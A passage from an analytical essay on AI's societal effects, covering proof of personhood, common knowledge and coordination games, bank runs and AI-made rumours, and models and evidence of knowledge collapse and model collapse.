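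Credentials would have done little to prevent the Arup fraud, because they show that someone is a person, not that he is the finance chief. They also do not show who wrote a message. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* gives the example of a public consultation that verifies everyone's identity. If most people use AI to write their comments, officials still know how many people responded, but they can no longer treat a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author knows or cares about the subject.

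Some people would find it hard to get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues note that refugees in particular could struggle. If websites required credentials, people without them would lose access to those sites. Even if credentials were optional, readers might start to dismiss anyone without one. But some 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and a well-designed credential might be easier for them to get.

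The privacy protection is also limited. Websites could still identify a user through her browser, her location or what she writes. People who don't understand or trust the cryptography might stop criticising their government, even if nobody could trace them. Issuers would have a great deal of power, and a hostile government could silence its critics by refusing them credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. This would reduce each issuer's power, but someone who qualified with five issuers could hold five credentials.

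Schroeder and colleagues write that proof of personhood is "no panacea", because criminals can hijack verified accounts and face or eye scans create privacy risks. They still consider better proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, periodically checking that an account still belongs to the same person, and charging a token subscription. A fee of one dollar a month would be small for most users, but someone running 10,000 fake accounts would pay $10,000 a month. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, and the fee might exclude some real users, such as refugees without bank cards.

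## Common knowledge and coordinated action

The forty residents who wrote to the councillor about a dangerous junction may not have known about one another. Each might have joined a protest outside the town hall if she had expected others to come. People often act together only when they know what others know, so a public statement can prompt collective action that private messages with the same content can't.

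### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose the police have figures showing that more people are injured at the junction than at any other in town. If one resident sees the figures and tells nobody, she has private knowledge. If the police post them to all forty residents in separate letters, the residents have mutual knowledge. Everyone knows the figures, but each may think she alone got a letter. If an officer reads the figures out at a meeting attended by all forty, they become common knowledge. Everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

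The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969). *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines it formally. If K(A) is the set of situations in which everyone knows A, then K(K(A)) is the set in which everyone knows that everyone knows A, and so on without end. A is common knowledge in the situations that belong to all of these sets.

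Nobody can think through an endless series, but an equivalent definition makes this unnecessary. An event is public if it can't happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. A fact is common knowledge if a public event has shown everyone that it is true. The officer's announcement is public because everyone in the room hears it and sees the others hearing it. Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, thinks people experience common knowledge as a simple feeling that something is out in the open. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. When a boy says so aloud, they learn that everyone else now knows it too.

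### Money, protest and law

Lewis was explaining conventions, which people follow because they expect others to follow them. Money is one of Pinker's examples. Someone selling an old couch accepts banknotes because she expects the supermarket to accept them, and the supermarket accepts them because it expects its suppliers to do so. If people start expecting others to raise prices, they raise their own, and the currency can quickly become worthless.

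Protest depends on common knowledge because it is dangerous to protest alone. The political scientist Michael Chwe modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the smallest protest she would join. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, explain that someone with a threshold of three must know that at least two others will take part. Three people with that threshold will all stay at home if they don't know one another's thresholds, even though all three would be willing to march together. Governments seem to understand this. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets.

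Chwe's protesters have to be certain that enough people will come, which in practice limits a protest to groups whose members all know one another. Burrell and Schoenebeck's model requires only that a large enough share of the population think it sufficiently likely that enough people will come. Many others can be unaware of the plan or doubt that it will happen.

People often obey the law out of fear of the police or ordinary decency, but what they expect of other people matters too. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *What Is Law?* (2012) that ordinary people do much of the enforcing. Customers can ruin a builder who cheats by refusing to hire him, but only if most of them refuse. Each customer will go to the trouble of finding another builder only if she expects the rest to agree that he did wrong. When a court rules publicly, everyone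 gets the same answer and knows that the others have it too.

Advertising offers some evidence that common knowledge is worth paying for. Chwe compared makers of products that people use together, such as beer and cars, with makers of products that people use alone, such as batteries and breakfast cereal. Pinker reports that the first group was willing to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes. A larger audience would explain a higher total price, but not a higher price per viewer. However, popular programmes may differ from others in ways besides audience size, and Chwe could control for only some of them.

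### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) described a situation in which messages are not as good as a public announcement, however many times people confirm them to one another.

Suppose the players in his game are Ana and Ben, who farm opposite banks of a river and each have a sluice gate. If a flood is coming, they should open both gates so that the water spreads thinly over the two farms. Otherwise they should keep both shut. If only one of them opens a gate, that farmer suffers badly.

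| | Normal spring | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their gates shut | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both open their gates | 0 each | 1 each |
| Only one opens | −2 for that farmer, 0 for the other | −2 for that farmer, 0 for the other |

Floods come in 40% of springs, and only Ana can see the water rising. When it does, her computer emails Ben's, his computer sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange then stops. Each farmer sees only how many emails his or her own computer has sent. They reason as follows:

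1. If there is no flood, Ana keeps her gate shut, because she has nothing to gain by opening it.
2. Suppose Ben has received no email. Either there is no flood (60%), or there is one and Ana's email got lost (40% × 10% = 4%). The chance that there is no flood is therefore about 94%, and he keeps his gate shut.
3. Suppose Ana has seen the flood and sent an email, but received no confirmation. Either her email got lost (10%), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (90% × 10% = 9%). There is a 53% chance that Ben heard nothing and, by step 2, is keeping his gate shut. Opening hers would bring her about −0.6 at best, so she keeps it shut and gets 0.
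4. Suppose Ben received the email and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53% chance that his confirmation got lost. Ana is then in the position described in step 3, with her gate shut, so he keeps his shut as well.
5. The same reasoning applies after every further email.

Both farmers know that a flood is coming, but both gates stay shut whether they exchange one confirmation or fifty. More reliable email wouldn't help. When a farmer gets no reply, it is always slightly more likely that their last email was lost than that the reply was, because the reply could be lost only if the email arrived.

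The argument depends on the payoffs. If a player lost 0.5 instead of 2 by opening a gate alone, step 3 would fail and Ana might open hers. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic timing, and for larger groups who meet in public but never all at once.

Uncertainty about when a message arrives is less serious than uncertainty about whether it does. On the traditional definition, common knowledge has to reach everyone at the same instant. Even words spoken in a video call never quite qualify, because the delay on the line varies. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, avoid this problem by defining common knowledge in terms of what each person knows when she sends or receives the message, whenever that is. By their definition, a letter that takes seven or eight hours by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge, as long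 as both sides are sure that the pigeon will arrive. The new definition doesn't help Ana and Ben, because they can't be sure that their messages will arrive.

### How sure people need to be

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a way round Rubinstein's problem by replacing "everyone knows" with "everyone believes with probability at least p" at every level, which they called common p-belief. Burrell and Schoenebeck explain that if p is high, people behave approximately as they would with common knowledge.

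Opening a gate is worthwhile for Ana or Ben if the other is at least two-thirds likely to open theirs. Their emails can't produce common belief that strong, because at some level of reasoning about each other's beliefs, one of them always thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to have missed the latest email.

A broadcast from a source that both farmers use can let them coordinate, which fifty confirmations could not do. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a river authority emails both farmers when a flood is coming, and each email has a 10% chance of getting lost. If Ben or Ana gets the email, they can be 90% sure that the other did too. If each opens on receiving the email, opening is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2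 = 0.7 to either of them.

The broadcast works only if each farmer expects the other to believe it. Suppose Ben believes the warning but thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana will take it for a fake. The chance that she opens her gate is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and he can still open his. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she won't believe it, the chance that she opens her gate falls to 63%, so he keeps his shut. If she has the same doubts about him, both gates stay shut even though both farmers believe the warning.

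Their cooperation is therefore fragile around this point, because a small increase in doubt ends it completely. A large population would probably respond more gradually, since some people need much less assurance than others before they act.

### How people actually play

People might not reason like Rubinstein's players. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested this with 802 online participants in a game called the Canteen Dilemma. Two colleagues arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to have coffee together in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise both should go to their offices. Each participant started with a $10 bonus. Participants lost a cent or two each if they went to the same place and had been confident that they would, but could lose up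 to $9.21 each if they went to different places.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to her office, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and goes to her office because of that risk. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only strategy without risk is for both always to go to their offices. Over ten rounds, that would have left each player with $9.80.

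Hardly anyone played this way. About 90% went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half went when they arrived at 8:50. The 680 online participants kept an average of $2.36, and more than half of them lost their whole bonus. When the researchers asked which arrival times would be safe if the two players could agree in advance, fewer than 4% correctly answered that none would be.

These results suggest that people can coordinate without some tenth level of knowledge. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time. Most failures involved someone who arrived at 8:50 and didn't know whether her colleague could come. If this is typical, AI would damage coordination most by making people doubt a public statement or doubt that others believe it. The results also suggest that people can lack common knowledge without noticing. Of the participants,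 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both players had arrived in time, though some may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense. People who overestimate what others know may act when nobody else does.

### Why public signals carry extra weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, calculated how strongly people react to public information when they want to match one another. Suppose investors are estimating what a company is worth, and each has a public report and some private evidence of her own. The precision of the report is α and the precision of her evidence is β, where higher precision means less random error. If she only wants to be right, she gives the report a weight of α/(α + β). If she gives weight r to matching other people's estimates and 1 − r to being right, the weight on the report becomes

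α / [α + β(1 − r)].

With α = β = 1 and r = 0.8, this is 1/1.2, or 0.83, against 0.5 for an investor who only wants to be right. Her choice is rational, because she learns from the report what the other investors have read as well as something about the company, while she learns little from her private evidence about what they will do. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find the same tendency in a broad class of economic models, where the wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and raises overall volatility.

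With the numbers above, if a forger makes the public report 10 points too high, the average estimate rises by 8.3 points. If he misleads one investor's private source by the same amount, her estimate rises by 1.7 points and the average hardly moves. If he uses AI to mislead every investor separately by 10 points, the average still rises by only 1.7, provided each investor thinks the evidence is hers alone.

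He can also do harm by discrediting a genuine report. If investors start to treat it as only a quarter as precise, the weight they give it falls from 0.83 to 0.56. They rely more on their private evidence, which differs from person to person, so their estimates become 2.7 times as spread out. They then coordinate less well, even though the report is just as accurate as before.

Morris and Shin also found that better public information can sometimes leave people worse off, because they overreact to its errors. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) argued that this happens only in very special circumstances. In the same example, the average squared error of investors' estimates is 1 with private evidence alone. Adding a public report of equal precision cuts it to 0.72, but adding one that is only a quarter as precise raises it to 1.43. A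 poor source that everybody follows can therefore be worse than no public source. Svensson has a good case that such sources are unusual, since a statistics office or a central bank normally knows more than one member of the public. His conclusion would fail only if AI made a major public source much less accurate and people kept following it.

### Bank runs

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Suppose 100 people each deposit £100, and the bank lends the money out. The loans will be worth £11,000 in a year, but the bank could sell them for only £8,000 today. If nearly everyone waits, those who do will get their money back with interest. If everyone tries to withdraw today, the first 80 get £100 each and the last 20 get nothing. Depositors should therefore do what they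 expect the others to do. A false rumour could ruin the bank even if nobody believed it, as long as each depositor thought that the others did.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed how fast a run can happen. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Many of its customers were technology companies with the same investors, who urged them to take their money out. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. More than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, but on 12 March the government promised to protect every depositor, so they no longer had to worry about what the others did. The run had nothing to do with AI, and the bad news that set it off was true. The same is true of the run on the cryptocurrency exchange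 FTX in November 2022, which Pinker traces to a leaked balance sheet and a public sale by a rival.

A false rumour can start a smaller bank run. In May 2019, messages on WhatsApp claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers queued at some London branches to empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and survived.

In 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper studied whether AI could produce such rumours cheaply. They used AI to write false news stories and social media posts about a bank's safety, then showed samples to 500 UK bank customers. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% were somewhat likely to. The companies estimated that £10 of advertising could lead customers to move up to £1 million in deposits.

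These figures probably overstate the danger. Saying in a survey that you would move your money is easy, and the estimate of £1 million assumes that people would do as they said. UK deposit insurance then covered £85,000 per person at each bank, so most customers had no reason to run. But the figures could be too low for a rumour that spreads in public. The survey showed people the rumour one by one, so it couldn't measure whether they would expect others to run, which is what matters most in Diamond and Dybvig's model. A depositor who sees that a post has 50,000 shares knows that many others have seen it, and the AI-run accounts that Schroeder and colleagues warn about could fake the shares as well as the post.

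### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. One of the accounts that posted it had a paid verification badge and a name that falsely suggested a link to the news agency Bloomberg. US share prices fell by a fraction of 1% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department and the Pentagon's police said there had been no explosion.

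The fall was smaller than the one in 2013 caused by a message from the Associated Press's hacked account. Traders trusted the Associated Press and knew that other traders did too. The picture in 2023 came mostly from accounts without that reputation.

The claim was also easy to check. The Pentagon stands beside busy roads a few miles from hundreds of journalists, so a real explosion would have produced dozens of other pictures almost at once. Traders knew this and knew that their rivals did, and anyone who bought while prices were down made a profit. Few public claims are so easy to check or so directly profitable to correct. A forged recording of a bank's chief executive admitting to hidden losses could take days to disprove, because outsiders cannot inspect the bank's accounts. The Pentagon case is therefore good evidence that markets can recover quickly from a crude fake about a visible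 event, but it is little guide to how they would respond to fakes about hidden ones.

### Do personalised answers remove shared reference points?

A newspaper reader knows that thousands of people have seen the same front page, but someone who asks a chatbot about the news gets an answer that nobody else sees. Even if the chatbot tells everyone the same facts, those facts may remain only mutual knowledge, as they did for the residents who received separate letters. Some people fear that as personalised answers replace shared sources, societies will lose the reference points they use to coordinate.

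Experiments support part of this. Bolander and colleagues cite several in which people chose differently after a public announcement than after private messages, even when some of those messages described what the other participants knew.

People can share a reference point without looking at it together, as long as each expects the others to look in the same place. A voter who looks up an election date on the official website can assume that anyone else who looks there will find the same date. A chatbot could serve the same purpose if people expected it to give everyone the same answer. They now have reason to doubt that it will, because answers vary with the wording of the question, the user's earlier conversations and the choice of model. Developers could reduce that variation for basic public facts. A chatbot can also tell its user what other people are likely to have heard, for example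 that a drug recall was the top story on every evening news bulletin.

Chatbots have not replaced public sources. In 2025 the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 7% of people across 48 countries and territories used them for news each week, a share that has probably grown since. In February of that year the Super Bowl drew about 128 million American viewers, then a record. Cable television and social media feeds had already divided audiences long before chatbots existed. Personalised answers may well weaken shared reference points, but this evidence falls well short of showing that they remove them. Researchers could test whether personalised answers have a weakening effect by giving two groups the same facts, one through a common bulletin and the other through separate chatbot conversations, then paying the members of each group for coordinating their choices.

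### Can people still know what others can check?

People may also lose shared verifiability, the ability to check a claim and know that others can check it too. A shopper doesn't weigh every bag of flour, partly because she knows that any customer or inspector could weigh one, and that the miller knows this too. If a claim takes special skill to check, an expert who has checked it and found it true still can't expect her neighbours to act on it. Losing shared verifiability would matter most in an emergency such as a war or a pandemic, when people have little time to persuade one another.

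People can still know that others are able to verify some claims. The traders who bought shares during the Pentagon scare did so because they expected the truth to come out quickly. Voters can still read the same published results, and a depositor can look up the insurance limit and assume that other depositors can too. The worry that people have lost this shared knowledge is more plausible for claims that rest on a single video or recording, since viewers struggle to tell whether these are genuine.

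People may also underestimate one another. Participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment judged their own scores at spotting AI-made videos fairly well but overrated their rank, so they must have underestimated how well others did. Psychologists have long observed a similar pattern, the third-person effect, in which people think the media influence others more than themselves. Someone who makes this mistake may believe a genuine warning but not act on it, because she expects a false denial to fool her neighbours. Publishing how well people actually spot AI-made videos might then help more than another warning about deepfakes.

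Signed recordings could restore some of the public's shared ability to verify events, but only if people know that others rely on the signatures. A signing standard has the same problem as the Macintosh, a new kind of computer in 1984 that few people would buy unless they expected others to. Apple introduced it with an advertisement during the Super Bowl, when, as Pinker points out, millions of viewers knew that millions of others were watching. Camera makers have so far promoted signed photographs mainly to news organisations and professional photographers. If only professionals know how to check a signature, it may convince a picture editor that a video is genuine, but it gives an ordinary viewer no reason to think her neighbours will believe it.

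## The shared stock of knowledge and who adds to it

People can check a claim only against what others have already found out and shared. Much of this shared knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems. A programmer who can't get past an error message posts a question on Stack Overflow, a public website for programming problems, and a stranger answers it. The page stays online, and thousands of people with the same error may use it. If a chatbot fixes her program in a minute, she has no reason to post, and nobody else learns from her case.

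Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, compare this to the overuse of common land. The comparison is loose in one respect, because reading an answer doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass. The danger is that too few people add new answers while the old ones go out of date.

### A model of how general knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, though for work on institutions. The model works as follows:

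1. To make a good decision, a person needs general knowledge, which is the same for everyone, and knowledge of her own case. A doctor needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Knowing the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
2. When she makes an effort to learn, she finds out about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge. She ignores the second benefit, because it goes almost entirely to other people.
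3. The community pools these small contributions, and the next generation starts with the result.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so it needs constant upkeep.
5. AI gives each person advice about her own case. The more accurate the advice, the less she gains from learning, so she makes less effort.
6. The next generation then starts with less general knowledge. This makes their effort less worthwhile too, and they cut it further.

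The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X. If a generation's effort adds c to it, and changes in the world add an uncertainty of d, the next generation starts with a precision given by

1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + d.

With X = 4, c = 1 and d = 0.05, the stock stays at 4, and people get the general part of a decision right 95% of the time. If AI halved c, the stock would settle at about 2.9, and people would get that part right 91% of the time. These figures leave out step 6, which would lower the stock further.

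Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. Suppose the stock is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, while the reward for effort falls by about 30%. If the elasticity is 4, people's effort also falls to a quarter. If it is lower, they do more than upkeep requires and the stock recovers, but if it is higher, they do too little and the stock dwindles to nothing.

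When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI shrinks general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. When it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little knowledge to stay above it eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs, and past a certain accuracy no amount is enough. Just before that point the stock is still substantial, so a slight improvement in the AI can lead to the eventual loss of a good deal of knowledge. General knowledge in this range is fragile in roughly Taleb's sense.

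### Why better advice can leave people worse off

Given the general knowledge that exists, each person in the model is better off with more accurate advice, even after she cuts her own effort. But that reduced effort leaves later generations with less general knowledge. The first improvements in advice bring large gains, but further improvements add little once the advice is nearly always right. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because there is less of it left. Under a mild technical condition, welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. For a very large community with an elasticity of 5, welfare is highest when accuracy is about 83% of the level at which knowledge collapses.

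Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate. The regulator would block the advice completely while people rebuilt general knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. This works only if enough knowledge remains for people to rebuild it without AI. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its own product less accurate, and that governments would struggle to check that foreign companies had done so.

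Better sharing of what people learn is a more practical remedy, and in the model it always makes people better off. But safety increases slowly as more people share. In a very large community, each doubling of the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy at which collapse occurs by the same amount.

### The assumptions behind the result

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. An elasticity of 4, the model's threshold for collapse, would be high. Labour economists usually find that the hours people work respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, though learning may respond more, since people can often stop learning without losing their jobs. The elasticity probably also varies between fields, since doctors must complete years of training whatever a chatbot can do, while hobby programmers don't have to understand their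 code. The threshold itself depends on the model's details. It would be 2 if halving people's effort cut their contribution to general knowledge to a quarter.

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge is more doubtful. The patient who takes amlodipine benefits from the right prescription even if she knows no pharmacology. She would need to understand even less if an AI system chose the drug, ordered it and monitored her blood pressure. Someone still has to find out which drugs work, but that could be a few thousand researchers whose effort doesn't depend on whether patients ask chatbots for advice.

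The model may be too optimistic in another respect. It keeps the AI's accuracy fixed while general knowledge disappears, but real AI systems get much of their knowledge from people. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a model in which heavy use of AI lowers the AI's own quality. One reason is that fewer people can still work unaided, so fewer notice the AI's mistakes, and those mistakes pass into what everyone else learns.

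### Losing rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) had already used the phrase "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing of what people know. Language models tend to give typical answers. If people rely on them, well-known facts and popular views get repeated while unusual ones drop out of circulation, and people may conclude that what they never see has little value. Knowledge can disappear this way even if everyone is as curious as before. Peterson mentions the recipe for Roman concrete as an example of knowledge that later builders lost.

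In his simulation, people choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and learning from a cheaper AI source that favours the middle of that range. With his default settings, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth when the AI source was discounted by 20% as when it had no discount. But people in the simulation can also notice that rare knowledge is valuable and pay to find it, and if enough of them do, they prevent the collapse.

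The two kinds of collapse need different remedies. A chatbot that offered several unusual answers would help with the problem Peterson describes, but would not restore the programmer's reason to post her question.

AI can also make what people write themselves less varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article in her own words. Other AI systems may later find the article and treat it as an independent opinion. Software that detects AI-written text would miss it, because a person wrote it. Journalists who read the same top results on Google cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

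### When AI models learn from AI output

Model collapse damages the AI models themselves. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process where each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually reflects the original data less accurately. Information about rare things disappears first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular disease, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model that learns only from a sample without the disease can't pass on any information about it to the next model. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

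Researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text that the previous version had written in imitation of Wikipedia. By the ninth round, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later versions became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles when the researchers kept none of the original text in the training data, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it in each round.

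*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when AI-written data were added to the original data instead of replacing them. Adding data is closer to what happens on the internet, where old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse can persist when real and AI-written data are mixed, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round of training.

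Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. One definition requires a model's errors to grow without limit, while another requires only that adding more data no longer helps. They conclude that several of the best-known disaster scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. That seems right for developers who keep their old data and choose new data carefully, and language models have continued to improve since 2022 even as AI-written text has spread across the internet. But old data contains no information about a new disease or a new programming language, so developers still depend on people to write about them.

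### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow provides the best evidence that people are contributing less. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users could not easily get access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and were down by about 25% by the end. These figures include both questions and answers. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, but this result is less certain.

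People posted fewer substantial questions as well as fewer trivial ones. The votes that posts received from other users hardly changed, and users with more than 100 earlier posts posted about 15% less. Posting fell more for popular programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training data.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024. The news site DevClass reported that users asked fewer than 4,000 questions in all of December 2025. AI doesn't explain all of the decline, because the site had already been losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year since 2016. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch et al., 2024) used a different method and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. It found no such effect on Reddit, perhaps because people also go there for company.

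Fewer posts may mean people have moved their conversations elsewhere, as Kallel and El Louadi note. But if a programmer asks a chatbot in private, other people can't read the exchange, correct it or add to it. The company that runs the chatbot may train its next model on the exchange, so later users might still benefit. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this move to private chats turns public knowledge into the private property of a few companies, whose competitors have less and less open data to learn from.

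*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from 2019 to 2025. Programmers used to review and comment on other people's work more in months when they produced more themselves. After mid-2022 this link weakened by about 44%. It weakened most for activities that AI can replace, such as asking for help. In a group of 237 programmers, the timing matched when each said they had started using AI. The link would also weaken if AI helped programmers write more code while they commented as often as before, so the finding doesn't show that they took part less in absolute terms.

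The evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation had improved its filters after finding that bots posing as people had inflated its figures for May and June. It blamed the fall on AI answers and social media, but had no comparison group to test this. In 2025 Lyu, Siderius and colleagues compared groups of articles and found that reading and editing fell more for popular new articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write than for other articles.

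Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from its readers, so a fall in readers could lead to a fall in editors. The loss of editors would be more serious, because people who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot still learn them, but are unlikely to correct the site if they never visit it.

### Whether people learn less and think more alike

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people stop learning because it is no longer worth the effort, and they could start again if it were. Cognitive offloading, one of the three mechanisms that Yang and colleagues describe, could also make people less able to learn or to work without help.

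The best-known study of how using ChatGPT affects thinking is weak. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. ChatGPT users showed less connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote correctly from the essay they had just written. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means worse thinking.

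Two other studies measured performance directly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial, carried out at Anthropic, in which 52 programmers learned to use unfamiliar software. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67%. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

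Different AI models also give very similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The models came from different companies, so asking a second chatbot may provide less of a second opinion than it seems to. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that when many people get information from a few similar models, fewer points of view circulate and the makers of those models gain influence over what the public thinks about.

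Some questions should get the same answer every time, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a drug. Uniformity does more harm in research, where progress often depends on somebody trying what others have ignored. Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in 2026, from an analysis of 41 million scientific papers, that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but as a group they covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Much of that AI was older than ChatGPT, and more productive scientists may simply have adopted it sooner.

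### What AI adds

People have made similar predictions about earlier technologies. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and Peterson mentions a twelfth-century Chinese scholar, Yeh Meng-te, who thought books had made scholars careless and helped errors spread. Both may have been partly right, but people gained far more knowledge through writing and printing than they lost. Kallel and El Louadi doubt new alarms because of this record. They also admit that AI differs from books in an important way, because it can do some of the reasoning itself, while books store the results.

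AI may also widen access to knowledge. A chatbot can explain a tax form in Yoruba at any hour, and beginners can ask it questions without being mocked, as they sometimes were on Stack Overflow. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025, secondary school students who attended six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor and a teacher improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short course. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

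AI can also make contributors more productive. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment, comparing Italian programmers on GitHub with French and Portuguese ones. Access to ChatGPT raised their output by about 6% and their sharing of knowledge with other programmers by about 10%. The opposite happened on Stack Overflow, possibly because many people there only wanted an answer, while open-source programmers already want others to use their software and so can put the time an assistant saves them into public work. The ban lasted only about a month, which is too short to show what happens once people have relied on AI for years.

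AI also produces general knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can look up. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When they add a term for AI's contributions to their simplified version of the model, they find that general knowledge can grow as AI improves.

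Acemoglu and colleagues had relaxed that assumption in an extension of their model. If AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge each period, the stock never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. They also let AI improve how people pool what they know, and found that sufficiently accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero unless pooling improves exponentially fast. The two papers disagree mainly because Kallel and El Louadi let AI's own discoveries increase with the accuracy of its advice.

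Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the field. In mathematics and games, a computer can easily check an AI system's work, so the system can add reliable knowledge without much human effort. But calculation alone isn't enough to establish whether a new drug is safe or what a town council decided last night. Someone has to run the trial or attend the meeting, and then publish what they found.

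## AI inside courts, universities and the press

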